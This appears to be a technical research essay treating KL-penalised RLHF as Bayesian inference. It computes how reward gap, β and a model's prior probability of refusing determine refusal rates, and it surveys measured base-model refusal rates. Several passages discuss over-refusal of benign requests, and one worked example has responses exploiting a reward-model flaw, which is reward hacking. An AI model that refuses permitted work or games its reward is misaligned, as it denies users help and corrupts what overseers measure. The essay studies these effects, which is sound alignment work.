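# Refusal as a Low-Probability Behaviour: Where Reading RLHF as Bayesian Inference Holds and Where It Breaks

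## Fine-tuning a language model as updating a probability distribution

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests. Asked how to synthesise methamphetamine, a model may write out a procedure, or it may refuse with a line such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives as the typical reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so both kinds of answer have some probability before any safety training. Developers can then train the model with a reward that scores refusals above compliance. This training may be enough to make the model refuse, or developers may first need to show it examples of refusals. The argument for examples is that refusals of this kind rarely appear in ordinary text, but some experiments provide evidence against this argument. A Bayesian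 reading of reward training treats the model's starting probabilities as the prior and the reward as the evidence, which lets us approach the question with calculations.

### The stages of training

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it continues a document and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with another question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example responses that people or other models wrote in advance, and produces an instruction-tuned model, which answers as an assistant would.

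Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of quality instead of examples. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to Lambert, the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022 used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

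Most RLHF implementations also keep a fixed copy of an earlier model, the reference model, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the trained model's response probabilities move away from the reference model's. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the movement, and its weight is β (beta). Lambert reports that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model. The model that training starts from is called the initial policy. Developers often use one model for both roles, but they don't have to.

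Lambert also describes an "elicitation" view, in which these later stages amplify valuable behaviours that the base model already has. If that view held for refusals, reward alone might be enough. However, Lambert expects it to hold only for lighter training recipes and offers it as a general intuition about capabilities, so it does not establish whether refusals work this way.

Refusing is also narrower than avoiding harm. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compare replies to a request for the electrical figures needed to ignite a pyrotechnic composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused flatly when the wording sounded more sinister, although both versions sought the same information. Given the innocent wording, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to professional standards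 and offered to draft a checklist for equipment vendors. Its training included a reward equal to helpfulness multiplied by safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer scores zero, and a curt refusal also scores low because it is safe but nearly useless. So a reward for avoiding harm need not be a reward for refusing. Below, "refusal" means a response that declines the request, while "harm avoidance" also includes safe partial help.

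### Deriving the target distribution

Fix one prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability for it, and r(y) its reward. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two models agree, and it becomes large when the trained model favours responses that the reference model finds very unlikely. KL-penalised training tries to maximise average reward minus β times this quantity:

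$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

To find the best possible π, define a new distribution by tilting the reference model towards high reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β[log π\*(y) + log Z − log π_ref(y)]. Put this into J, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

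$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique optimum, and it is called the target distribution. Fan (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

To illustrate the effect of β, suppose the reference model gives response A probability 0.8 and response B probability 0.2, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. The target then gives B a probability of about 0.22 when β = 10, about 0.40 when β = 1, and more than 0.999 when β = 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, points out that as β shrinks towards zero, the target concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model supports. A response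 with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the weight of the evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior. The reference model π_ref is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) represents the evidence, and the target is the posterior. The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

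The Bayesian reading is most literal when the requirement is a plain yes or no. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The target is π_ref(y)b(y)/Z, where b(y) is 1 for a response without curses and 0 for a response with one. (The paper swaps these two values by mistake, which would keep only the responses with curses.) Z is the probability that the reference model avoids cursing, so the target is exactly the reference model's distribution conditional on not cursing. Responses without curses keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

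Applying the same rule to a dangerous request again shows the difference between refusing and avoiding harm. If a reference model gives 90% of its probability to harmful instructions, 9% to aimless but harmless text and 1% to refusals, conditioning it on harmlessness produces 90% aimless text and 10% refusals. The constraint removes all the harm but doesn't make refusal the usual reply, because it does not favour refusals over aimless text.

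### Why the penalty is there

Korbak and colleagues explain the need for the KL penalty by describing what happens without it. If β is zero, J is the average reward, and the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first place. They call this distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a better reward would prevent it, because a learner that had tried every possible response would still settle on the top one, and even a perfect measure of human preference has a maximum. They cite reports of falling fluency and diversity in work on translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the pressure towards collapse to the objective itself, but describes the KL penalty less favourably, as a counterweight that developers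 must tune with care.

Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that there is a case for giving users only the best response in tasks such as translation. But they argue that a full distribution lets developers measure a model's uncertainty, and that the single likeliest output is often poor. For refusals, the case for a single response seems stronger than these objections, because a model that answered every request for a bomb recipe with the same polite sentence would lose little that anybody values. Collapse does harm on ordinary requests, where the same training also applies and variety is worth having.

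With the penalty restored, increasing J is equivalent to reducing the divergence from π to π\*, as the last equation of the derivation shows. This is variational inference, in which statisticians approximate an unwieldy posterior by searching a family of more manageable distributions for the one nearest to it. In RLHF, the family is the set of distributions the network can express under some setting of its weights, and it may well not include π\*.

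Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF works because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it pursues reward. Reward maximisation without the KL penalty degenerates, whereas generative distributional control gets results comparable with KL-penalised training, even though it minimises a different divergence from a chosen target and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. Some later results count against this argument. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), a study of training on task rewards, cites four papers from 2025 that report better performance with no KL penalty. When β is zero, the formula for the target no longer applies, so the Bayesian reading has no posterior. The reading still fits RLHF as most developers practise it, with the penalty.

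### Defining the target and reaching it

For refusals, the most useful idea in Korbak and colleagues' paper is the separation of modelling from inference. Modelling defines the target distribution, and inference is the attempt to produce responses that follow it.

The reference model, the reward and β completely determine the target. The learning algorithm, the number of sampled responses, the length of training and the initial policy affect only how close the trained model comes to it.

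Because the jobs are separate, different procedures can have the same target. RLHF changes the model's weights. Filtering leaves the weights unchanged and draws responses until one follows the rule, which reproduces the yes/no target above exactly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) targets the KL-penalised optimum for proprietary models whose weights the researchers cannot access. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel. A small, separately trained network predicts how much reward each attempt will go on to earn, and the method periodically drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones. If the predictions were exact, the distribution of surviving attempts would approach the target as the number of attempts grew. In simulated online shopping, science experiments and Minecraft-style crafting, the method beat prompting. With enough computation, it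 also beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that needs access to the weights.

A practical training run is not guaranteed to reach the posterior. Fan equates the target of RLHF with the posterior but expressly does not claim that working algorithms reach that target. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, likewise says that RLHF conditions a model on preferences "in the limit", and distinguishes this from the stronger hypothesis of Hubinger and colleagues (2023) that models trained with RLHF in practice are best seen as conditional models.

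If a model still complies with a dangerous request after RLHF, the target distribution itself may favour compliance, because the reward for refusing was too small for the chosen β or because the reference model gave refusals too little probability. Alternatively, the target may consist almost wholly of refusals, but the training run never came near it, for example because the model never happened to write a refusal that the reward could reinforce. Both failures can produce the same behaviour, but fixing a bad target requires changing the reward, β or the reference model, while fixing a run that fell short of a good target requires more samples, a better algorithm or a better starting point.

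Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals can change both the prior and the initial policy. If the fine-tuned model serves as the reference, the examples change the prior and therefore the target. If it serves only as the initial policy, the target is unchanged, but the examples make it easier to reach. Developers who use one instruction-tuned model for both roles get both effects, so they cannot tell from an improvement after SFT alone which effect produced it.

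### Where the likeness to Bayes is loose

The derivation of the target is ordinary algebra and is valid whatever its terms are called, but calling exp(r/β) a likelihood implies more than the algebra shows. In a standard Bayesian calculation, the likelihood is the probability of an observation under a hypothesis, and the data determine how strong the evidence is. In RLHF, the designer chooses the reward and β, and exp(r/β) is not the probability of anything observed.

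In the appendix to their paper, Korbak and colleagues require the reward never to be positive in order to close this gap, so that exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as a probability. They then introduce a yes/no "optimality variable" that, given response y, is "yes" with probability exp(r(y)). With β set to 1, the target is the distribution of responses given a "yes". This construction is natural for some rewards. For example, if r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the reference model conditioned on inoffensiveness. But a typical reward model's scores have no such meaning, and the optimality variable is then a formal convenience. Fan more carefully calls the target a "Gibbs posterior", the product of a generalised Bayesian update, and exp(r/β) only a "pseudo-likelihood".

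Reward scores have some connection with real judgements. In the usual training objective for reward models, which Korbak's thesis sets out, the difference between two scores is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of p/(1−p)) that an annotator prefers one response to the other. At β = 1, therefore, the target multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by the odds of human preference. This is the closest the reward comes to a likelihood, and the match does not hold at other values of β. If annotators prefer a refusal to compliance by 2 to 1, the factor is 2 at β = 1 and 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, at β = 0.1, although the developers have only changed a setting and the annotators have supplied no further judgements. Korbak and colleagues admit that their perspective gives little guidance on such settings and does not explain a regular relation between reward and KL divergence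 that experimenters find during training.

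## How much reward a rare refusal needs

Suppose a reference model refuses a dangerous request once in a thousand samples, or once in a million. We can use that rate, the reward and β to calculate whether refusals make up most of the target distribution.

Sort every possible response to one prompt into refusals, R, and the rest, C, which includes harmful answers, safe partial help and irrelevant text. Let p be the refusal prior, meaning the total probability that the reference model gives to R, and let p\* be the total that the target gives to R. Assume for now that every refusal earns the reward r_R and every other response earns r_C. Summing the target formula over each group gives

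$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{r_R/\beta}}{Z},\qquad 1-p^*=\frac{(1-p)\,e^{r_C/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Divide the first equation by the second, so that Z cancels, and take logarithms:

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{r_R-r_C}{\beta}.$$

The log-odds of refusal in the target equal the log-odds under the reference model plus the reward gap divided by β. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives equivalent formulas for any reward with the values 0 and 1. Rewards of 0 and −1 have the same effect, because only the gap matters. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a normalising constant that covers both schemes.

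The prior in this formula is the total probability of all wordings of a refusal. If each token in a particular 20-token refusal has probability one half, that refusal has a probability of about one in a million, but a thousand equally likely variants would bring the prior to about 0.001.

### Worked values

A reward gap of 1 with β = 0.1 adds 10 to the log-odds of refusal, which multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,026. The table applies this to three illustrative priors and repeats the calculation with β halved.

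| Refusal prior | Refusals in target, β = 0.1 | Refusals in target, β = 0.05 | Reward gap for even odds, β = 0.1 | KL cost of certain refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96% | over 99.99% | 0.69 | 6.9 nats |
| 0.0001 | 69% | over 99.99% | 0.92 | 9.2 nats |
| 0.000001 | 2% | 99.8% | 1.38 | 13.8 nats |

In the last row, when β is 0.1, the odds of refusal rise from 1:1,000,000 to about 1:45, so refusals still make up only about 2% of the target. Halving β squares the multiplier to about 485 million, which raises refusals to 99.8% of the target.

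Setting p\* to one half in the formula gives the reward gap at which refusals and other responses are equally likely:

$$r_R-r_C=\beta\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

This gap grows only with the logarithm of the prior's rarity. Making refusals a thousand times rarer, from 0.001 to 0.000001, doubles it.

A gap of 1 is not large for a reward model trained on human comparisons. The model's scores are on a log-odds scale, so a gap of 1 means that annotators prefer the refusal about 73% of the time. If they preferred it 99% of the time, the gap would be about 4.6. At β = 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of refusal by 99¹⁰, or roughly 10²⁰, which is enough to overcome almost any prior. At β = 1, it would multiply the odds by only 99, raising a prior of one in a million to about one in ten thousand.

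Even a target that refuses 99.8% of the time fails to refuse about once in 490 samples, which may be too often if a user can keep asking. If the prior probability of refusal is one in a million, reducing the probability of non-refusal to one in a million means adding 27.6 to the log-odds of refusal, twice the amount needed to reach even odds. With a reward gap of 1, β would have to be about 0.036.

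### When rewards vary within a group

Real reward models don't give every refusal the same score. The exact formula for the general case replaces the two fixed rewards with averages:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid R\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid C\right]}.$$

Each expectation averages exp(r/β), rather than the reward itself, over the reference model's responses within one group, so a few high-scoring responses can dominate it.

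Suppose all refusals score 1 and all other responses score 0, except for one in a thousand that exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 1.5. The mean reward of the non-refusals is only 0.0015. But at β = 0.1, these exploits raise the average of exp(r/β) among non-refusals from 1 to about 3,270, which cuts the multiplier in favour of refusal from 22,026 to about 6.7. With a refusal prior of 0.001, the target's refusal rate drops from 96% to 0.7%. Developers can estimate such averages by sampling the reference model, as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does for the average over all responses, but a small sample could easily miss the rare exploits that account for nearly all of the non-refusal average.

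### The cost of certainty and the case of zero

The KL penalty puts a price on moving from a low refusal rate to a high one. To make refusal certain while changing nothing else, keep only the refusals and divide their probabilities by p. Every remaining response is then 1/p times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p). This is the last column of the table, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. No distribution that always refuses has a smaller divergence. Dymetman also gives the least divergence at which a model can reach any lower rate μ:

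$$\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{p}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}.$$

For a prior of one in a million, a refusal rate of 99% costs 13.6 nats, barely less than certainty.

Multiplying the KL divergence by β converts it into a penalty in units of reward. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always refusing is 0.69 if the prior probability of refusal is 0.001, and 1.38 if it is one in a million. A reward gap of 1 exceeds the first penalty but not the second, which is why the target mostly refuses in the first row of the table and rarely does in the last. Halving β reduces the second penalty to 0.69, so the reward gap then exceeds it.

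A low prior therefore increases the reward needed to make refusal likely in the target, but only a prior of exactly zero rules refusal out. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that if the reference model gives rewarded responses zero probability, the optimum is the reference model itself. Giving those responses any probability would make the KL divergence infinite, and no finite reward could offset that.

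Standard language models do not reach this boundary, because their softmax function turns a finite score for each possible next token into a positive probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite response the generation rules permit therefore has some probability, provided that no tokens are masked out. They add that many correct responses are so improbable that no practical number of samples would reveal them. If refusals are that rare, training on the model's own samples may never produce one to reward, whatever the target.

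### Does the penalty suppress rare responses?

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a stronger effect they call "Low-Density Suppression". They argue that KL-penalised training multiplies the reference model's probabilities and so amplifies a rare response only in proportion to its initial probability, which leaves rare responses effectively inaccessible even when rewarded. If this were true of the target, no practical reward could make a rare refusal common.

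However, their target is the same tilted distribution used here, and it raises the probability of rare rewarded responses. Wu and colleagues prove that with rewards of 0 and 1, the target multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by the same factor, which is never less than 1. For a refusal prior of one in a million, a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 21,550. Refusals may still be uncommon afterwards, as in the table, but the penalty has not suppressed them.

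Lee and colleagues are right in a narrower case, where the rare response competes with a common one that earns the same reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the target then preserves the ratio of their probabilities for any β. Refusals therefore cannot overtake a more common, equally rewarded harmless response, which is why conditioning on harmlessness left aimless text more common than refusals.

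A rare response can become more probable than a common one if it earns more reward. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with two well-rewarded responses. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less probable under the reference model. The formula predicts that the rarer response becomes the more probable one once β falls below about 0.13. In the simulation, the switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

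Lee and colleagues also cite a theorem that training can make a rewarded response detectable only if it was already detectable in the reference model. But detectability in the theorem depends on how many responses are sampled during training, so the theorem concerns which responses training can find, not how much probability the target distribution assigns them.

Evidence from practical training is mixed. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compared success rates on mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning. Success rates on problems that the base model rarely solved rose on average, which is evidence against a general rule that training suppresses rare successes. But of two competition problems that the base model had each solved in 14 of 128 attempts, one trained model solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. Across the pairs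 of base and trained models, 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve collapsed like the second, with the trained model typically repeating a single wrong answer.

Neither result fits the log-odds formula, under which equal priors and equal reward gaps should give equal outcomes and a rewarded group should never lose probability. Yang proposes that the optimum depends on the reference probabilities raised to some power. If the power is greater than 1, a group gains when its probability is concentrated on a few responses, so one dominant wrong answer can beat correct answers spread over many wordings. If the power is 1, Yang's equation reduces to the log-odds formula. The study did not test refusals. It shows that the formula can mispredict the outcome of training, but not that the target is wrong, because the training runs may not have come close to any target.

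### One β for every prompt

In the table, a small β looks like an easy way to make up for a low prior. By Dymetman's calculations, a target in which 90% of responses earn the reward requires a β of about 0.45 if the prior is 0.5 and about 0.23 if it is 0.1. The same formula gives 0.11 for a prior of 0.001 and 0.062 for a prior of one in a million.

But developers normally choose one β for the whole training run, so a β small enough to make the rarest refusals likely also applies to every other prompt. Consider a harmless question with two acceptable answers that are equally likely under the reference model and whose rewards differ by 0.5. At β = 0.23, the target makes the higher-scoring answer about 9 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.062, it makes it about 3,000 times as likely, even though the reward difference may only reflect a quirk of the reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues give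 a more extreme example with β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. There, a reward difference of only 0.1 produces a factor of more than 10⁴³. With a reward gap of 1, this β would outweigh any refusal prior that a developer could measure, but it would also leave almost no variety among answers with unequal rewards.

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result for groups of similar responses, called strategies. Once the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies, divided by β, passes a finite threshold, the KL-penalised optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. The penalty was supposed to prevent this collapse, which does harm mainly on ordinary requests.

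The KL penalty is much larger for refusing a harmful prompt than for answering a harmless one. If the prior probability of refusal is one in a million on both, always refusing the harmful prompt gives a divergence of 13.8 nats, while never refusing the harmless one gives about a millionth of a nat. The penalty also discourages unnecessary refusals. Refusing the harmless prompt 5% of the time would give a divergence of about 0.49 nats, or a penalty of 0.049 units of reward at β = 0.1. If answering earns 1 more unit of reward than refusing, those refusals would also lose 0.05 in reward, so the penalty almost doubles the total loss. Lowering β to obtain refusals on harmful prompts weakens this protection against unnecessary refusals.

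The objective has a separate optimum for each prompt, so in the ideal target the two kinds of prompt do not share a limit on divergence. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, and learning to refuse one request can make it more likely to refuse another. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B complied with only 0.30% of harmful requests but also refused 11.12% of benign ones. But across 21 models the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03), so refusing harmful requests does not seem to require refusing harmless ones at any fixed rate. The audit measured behaviour, not KL divergence, and the models differed in much more than β.

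Developers can avoid the conflict by changing the reward instead of β. Only the ratio of the gap to β enters the formula, so at β = 0.1, doubling the gap on harmful prompts from 1 to 2 gives the same 99.8% refusal rate as halving β, without affecting harmless prompts. A fixed bonus for refusals also preserves the relative probabilities of different refusals, whereas a smaller β would exaggerate small differences between their scores. The method depends on identifying harmful prompts correctly, because the bonus would push the model just as strongly to refuse a harmless request mislabelled as harmful.

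Matrenok and colleagues show that a different objective automatically adjusts the strength of the penalty to each prompt. It rewards the model if at least one of k responses succeeds, and its optimum matches that of ordinary training with a smaller effective β where success is rare and a larger one where success is common. With k = 2, a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, their equation raises the target refusal rate from 2% to about 34% for a prior of one in a million, but lowers it from 96% to about 63% for a prior of 0.001. The objective gives its reward even if only one of the two responses is a refusal, whereas safety on a dangerous request requires both to avoid harm.

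## How often pretrained models refuse

The log-odds formula works for any refusal prior, but a prior of one in three requires a very different reward from a prior of one in a million. Several measurements contradict the common assumption that base models rarely or never refuse, at least for prompts that look like a conversation with an assistant. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption when it states that "base models do not refuse harmful requests".

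### Measured refusal rates

In September 2024, four researchers published a test of how often base models refuse harmful requests. They gave 100 such requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each, which for LLaMA 1 was Vicuna 7B. Each model answered every request once by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at every step. A response counted as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

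The layout of the prompt affects these numbers. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers changed the label on its turns from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1, they left out Vicuna's system prompt, an opening description of a helpful and polite AI assistant, because it might have influenced the model's behaviour.

In a follow-up, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt added only the labels "User" and "Assistant". With Vicuna's system prompt, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were claims that the model was incapable or did not understand. One explanation is that the description in the system prompt leads the model to write as a particular character. So a base model has no single refusal prior, because the prior depends on the whole prompt, including any text that the developers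 put around the request.

This may explain part of the disagreement with Arditi and colleagues, who gave their base models the instruction and a line break, with no sign that an assistant should answer. They recorded the models' internal activity, not how often the models refused. Their statement could be true of bare instructions but false of labelled conversations.

Later papers tested three more base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a refusal rate of 21% for Llama-3.1-8B, which rose to 99% after supervised fine-tuning. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on two sets of harmful requests.

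| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 48% (JailbreakBench) | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% (AdvBench) | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48% (BeaverTails), 55% (HarmBench) | 0.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% (BeaverTails), 61% (HarmBench) | 5.2% |

Yu and colleagues also list a Mistral model among their pretrained models, with a refusal rate of 16% on BeaverTails. But they say they used Mistral's instruction-tuned version, because the base model did not follow the instruction format reliably. This version refused only 36% of HarmBench requests, fewer than either of the two real base models, so learning to follow instructions evidently doesn't guarantee a high refusal rate.

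The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. The harmless prompts for the last two models come from XSTest, a set of safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones. If these base models were only reacting to alarming words, they should have refused many more of these questions.

All the harmful-request rates are rough, partly because refusals are hard to count. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* includes "I don't" and "I am not" in its list of refusal phrases, but these can also begin sentences that aren't refusals. A model can also say it refuses and then comply. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, a model says it cannot provide a script for illegal activities, then outlines how to break into a chemical facility. The same thing must have happened in Yu and colleagues' test. They counted 88 refusals from Llama-3-8B on 159 HarmBench requests, while a safety classifier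 marked 77 of its answers as harmful. These add up to 165, so at least six answers were counted as both refusals and harmful.

Harmfulness rates give only an upper limit on how often a base model cleanly refuses, since a rambling answer can also be harmless. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) reports that the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 harmful instructions, so they cleanly refused at most 31.4% and 14.6%.

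### From a greedy rate to a refusal prior

In the log-odds formula, p is the total probability of refusing one particular prompt. These percentages come from greedy tests, which record one yes or no per prompt and average over prompts, so none of them is a value of p.

Suppose every refusal to some request starts with the word "I", which has probability 0.3, and compliance can start with any of four other words, each with probability 0.175. Greedy decoding then refuses, although the model would comply in 70% of random samples. If the probabilities were swapped, with four openings for refusal and one for compliance, greedy decoding would comply with a request that the model refuses in 70% of random samples.

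Averaging over prompts also obscures how the prior varies between them. Suppose two hypothetical base models both refuse 48% of the time when sampled over 100 prompts. The first has a refusal prior of 0.48 on every prompt. The second is almost certain to refuse 48 of them and has a prior of one in a million on the other 52. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the average refusal probability under the target distribution is more than 99.99% for the first model. For the second it is only about 49%, because the formula raises a prior of one in a million to just 2%.

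When a model's greedy answer is a refusal, each token was the most likely one at that step, so the prior probability of refusing that prompt is unlikely to be tiny. Even a prior of 0.01 gives a target that refuses more than 99% of the time at the same gap and β. But when the greedy answer complies, the prior could be 0.4 or one in a billion. So for roughly half of the JailbreakBench requests, and for nearly four-fifths of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, we don't know whether refusals are common enough to be easy to reinforce.

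Researchers can measure a pretrained model's prior probability of refusal directly by drawing many random responses to each prompt, with the temperature and template that later training will use, and having people or a reliable classifier count the refusals. This works for moderately small priors. If 3,000 samples contain no refusal, the prior is probably below 0.001 (the usual 95% bound). A bound of one in a million would require about three million samples per prompt.

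For rarer refusals it is cheaper to read the model's probabilities. Choose a list of refusal openings, none of which is the beginning of another, and multiply each opening's probability by the fraction of its continuations that really refuse. Their sum is a lower bound on the prior for prompt x:

$$p(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{o}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid x)\,\Pr(\text{refusal}\mid x,o).$$

For example, if three openings have probabilities of 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001, and 90% of their continuations refuse, the prior is at least 0.0063. Computing the openings' probabilities takes no sampling, and estimating the share of continuations that refuse takes only a few samples per opening. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that this share can be high. When they forced the two base models to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", only 2.1% of Llama-2-7B's answers and 1.0% of Gemma-7B's were harmful. Some of the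 other answers may have drifted off the subject rather than refused, so these figures don't give the exact share.

An informal experiment, *Are base models aligned by default?*, comes closer to measuring the prior than the greedy tests do. It describes 28 situations in which a user asks an AI for something objectionable, such as a phishing email, and ends each with "I would choose to". It then compares the total next-token probability of refusing verbs, such as "refuse" and "decline", with that of complying verbs, such as "help" and "write". In the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, refusing verbs had a probability of 0.002 and complying verbs 0.150. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.115 and 0.035. The odds of a refusing verb against a complying one therefore rose from about 1:75 to more than 3:1.

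That is a large change in the log-odds, about 5.5, which suggests that the prior may increase with model size. But the two groups of verbs together had only about 15% of the probability in either model, and the refusing group sometimes included milder words such as "clarify" and "suggest". Predicting that an AI would choose to refuse is also different from refusing a request.

### Where the refusals come from

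The prior probability that a pretrained model refuses a request depends on how often people refuse similar written requests. The argument that refusals must be taught starts from their rarity in ordinary text, but even if they are rare there, the prior need not be low, because it is conditional on the request. Suppose one web page in a million contains a request for help with a crime followed by a reply, and half of those replies are refusals. Such refusals would appear on only one page in two million, but a model that had learned the pattern perfectly would refuse half of these requests.

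The first suspected explanation for the 2024 results was that ChatGPT conversations had contaminated the pretraining data. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users posted many of their conversations on the web, and companies collected web text to train later models. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's.

LLaMA 1 is useful here because all of its web text dates from before November 2022. Its other sources, such as books and computer code, made up less than a tenth of the data and are unlikely to have contained ChatGPT's refusals. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can learn to refuse without seeing ChatGPT's refusals. Pythia's 13% refusal rate also supports this, since its training text, the Pile, dates from 2020. Contamination may still affect how later models phrase their refusals. LLaMA 1's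 were short and blunt, while Vicuna, the chat model built on it, gave long moral explanations. LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, which could explain some of the difference.

A second explanation is that developers no longer pretrain on plain web text. Alibaba used existing Qwen models to filter and write pretraining data for Qwen2, and it mixed in instruction data, as it had for earlier Qwen models. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Instruction data could contain refusals. Filtering could raise the prior probability of refusal without adding refusals, because removing harmful answers makes refusals a larger share of the remaining text. Critics of the 2024 test argued on these grounds that Qwen and Gemma were not base models in the old sense, and the experimenters accepted this as a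 limitation.

Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with such an effect. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 52.9% of the time and Qwen-2.5-7B only 7.5%. But the two models differ in many ways besides their data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from instruction data or filtering.

Neither practice explains LLaMA 1 very well. The experimenters' best guess is that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common online. This fits their observation that LLaMA 1, when pushed towards refusing, often generated claims that it did not understand the request or wasn't capable of it. They called these "incompetent refusals", and Pythia produced them too.

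If ignorance alone explained these refusals, though, we would expect base models to refuse hard harmless requests about as often as harmful ones. The 3% rate doesn't rule this out, because the harmless requests in the 2024 test were mostly easy. A better test would be to give base models hard harmless requests, or to count how people in an open collection such as the Pile reply when someone asks for help with something dangerous.

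A prior of 0.3 has the same effect in the formula whether it comes from forum posts, ChatGPT transcripts or instruction data. But the source matters for the claim that pretraining on human text leaves refusals too rare to reinforce. Qwen and Gemma are weak evidence against that claim, because their developers may have put refusals into the data. LLaMA 1 and Pythia are better evidence, but many of their refusals may be versions of "I don't know", and a developer who wants principled refusals might not reward those.

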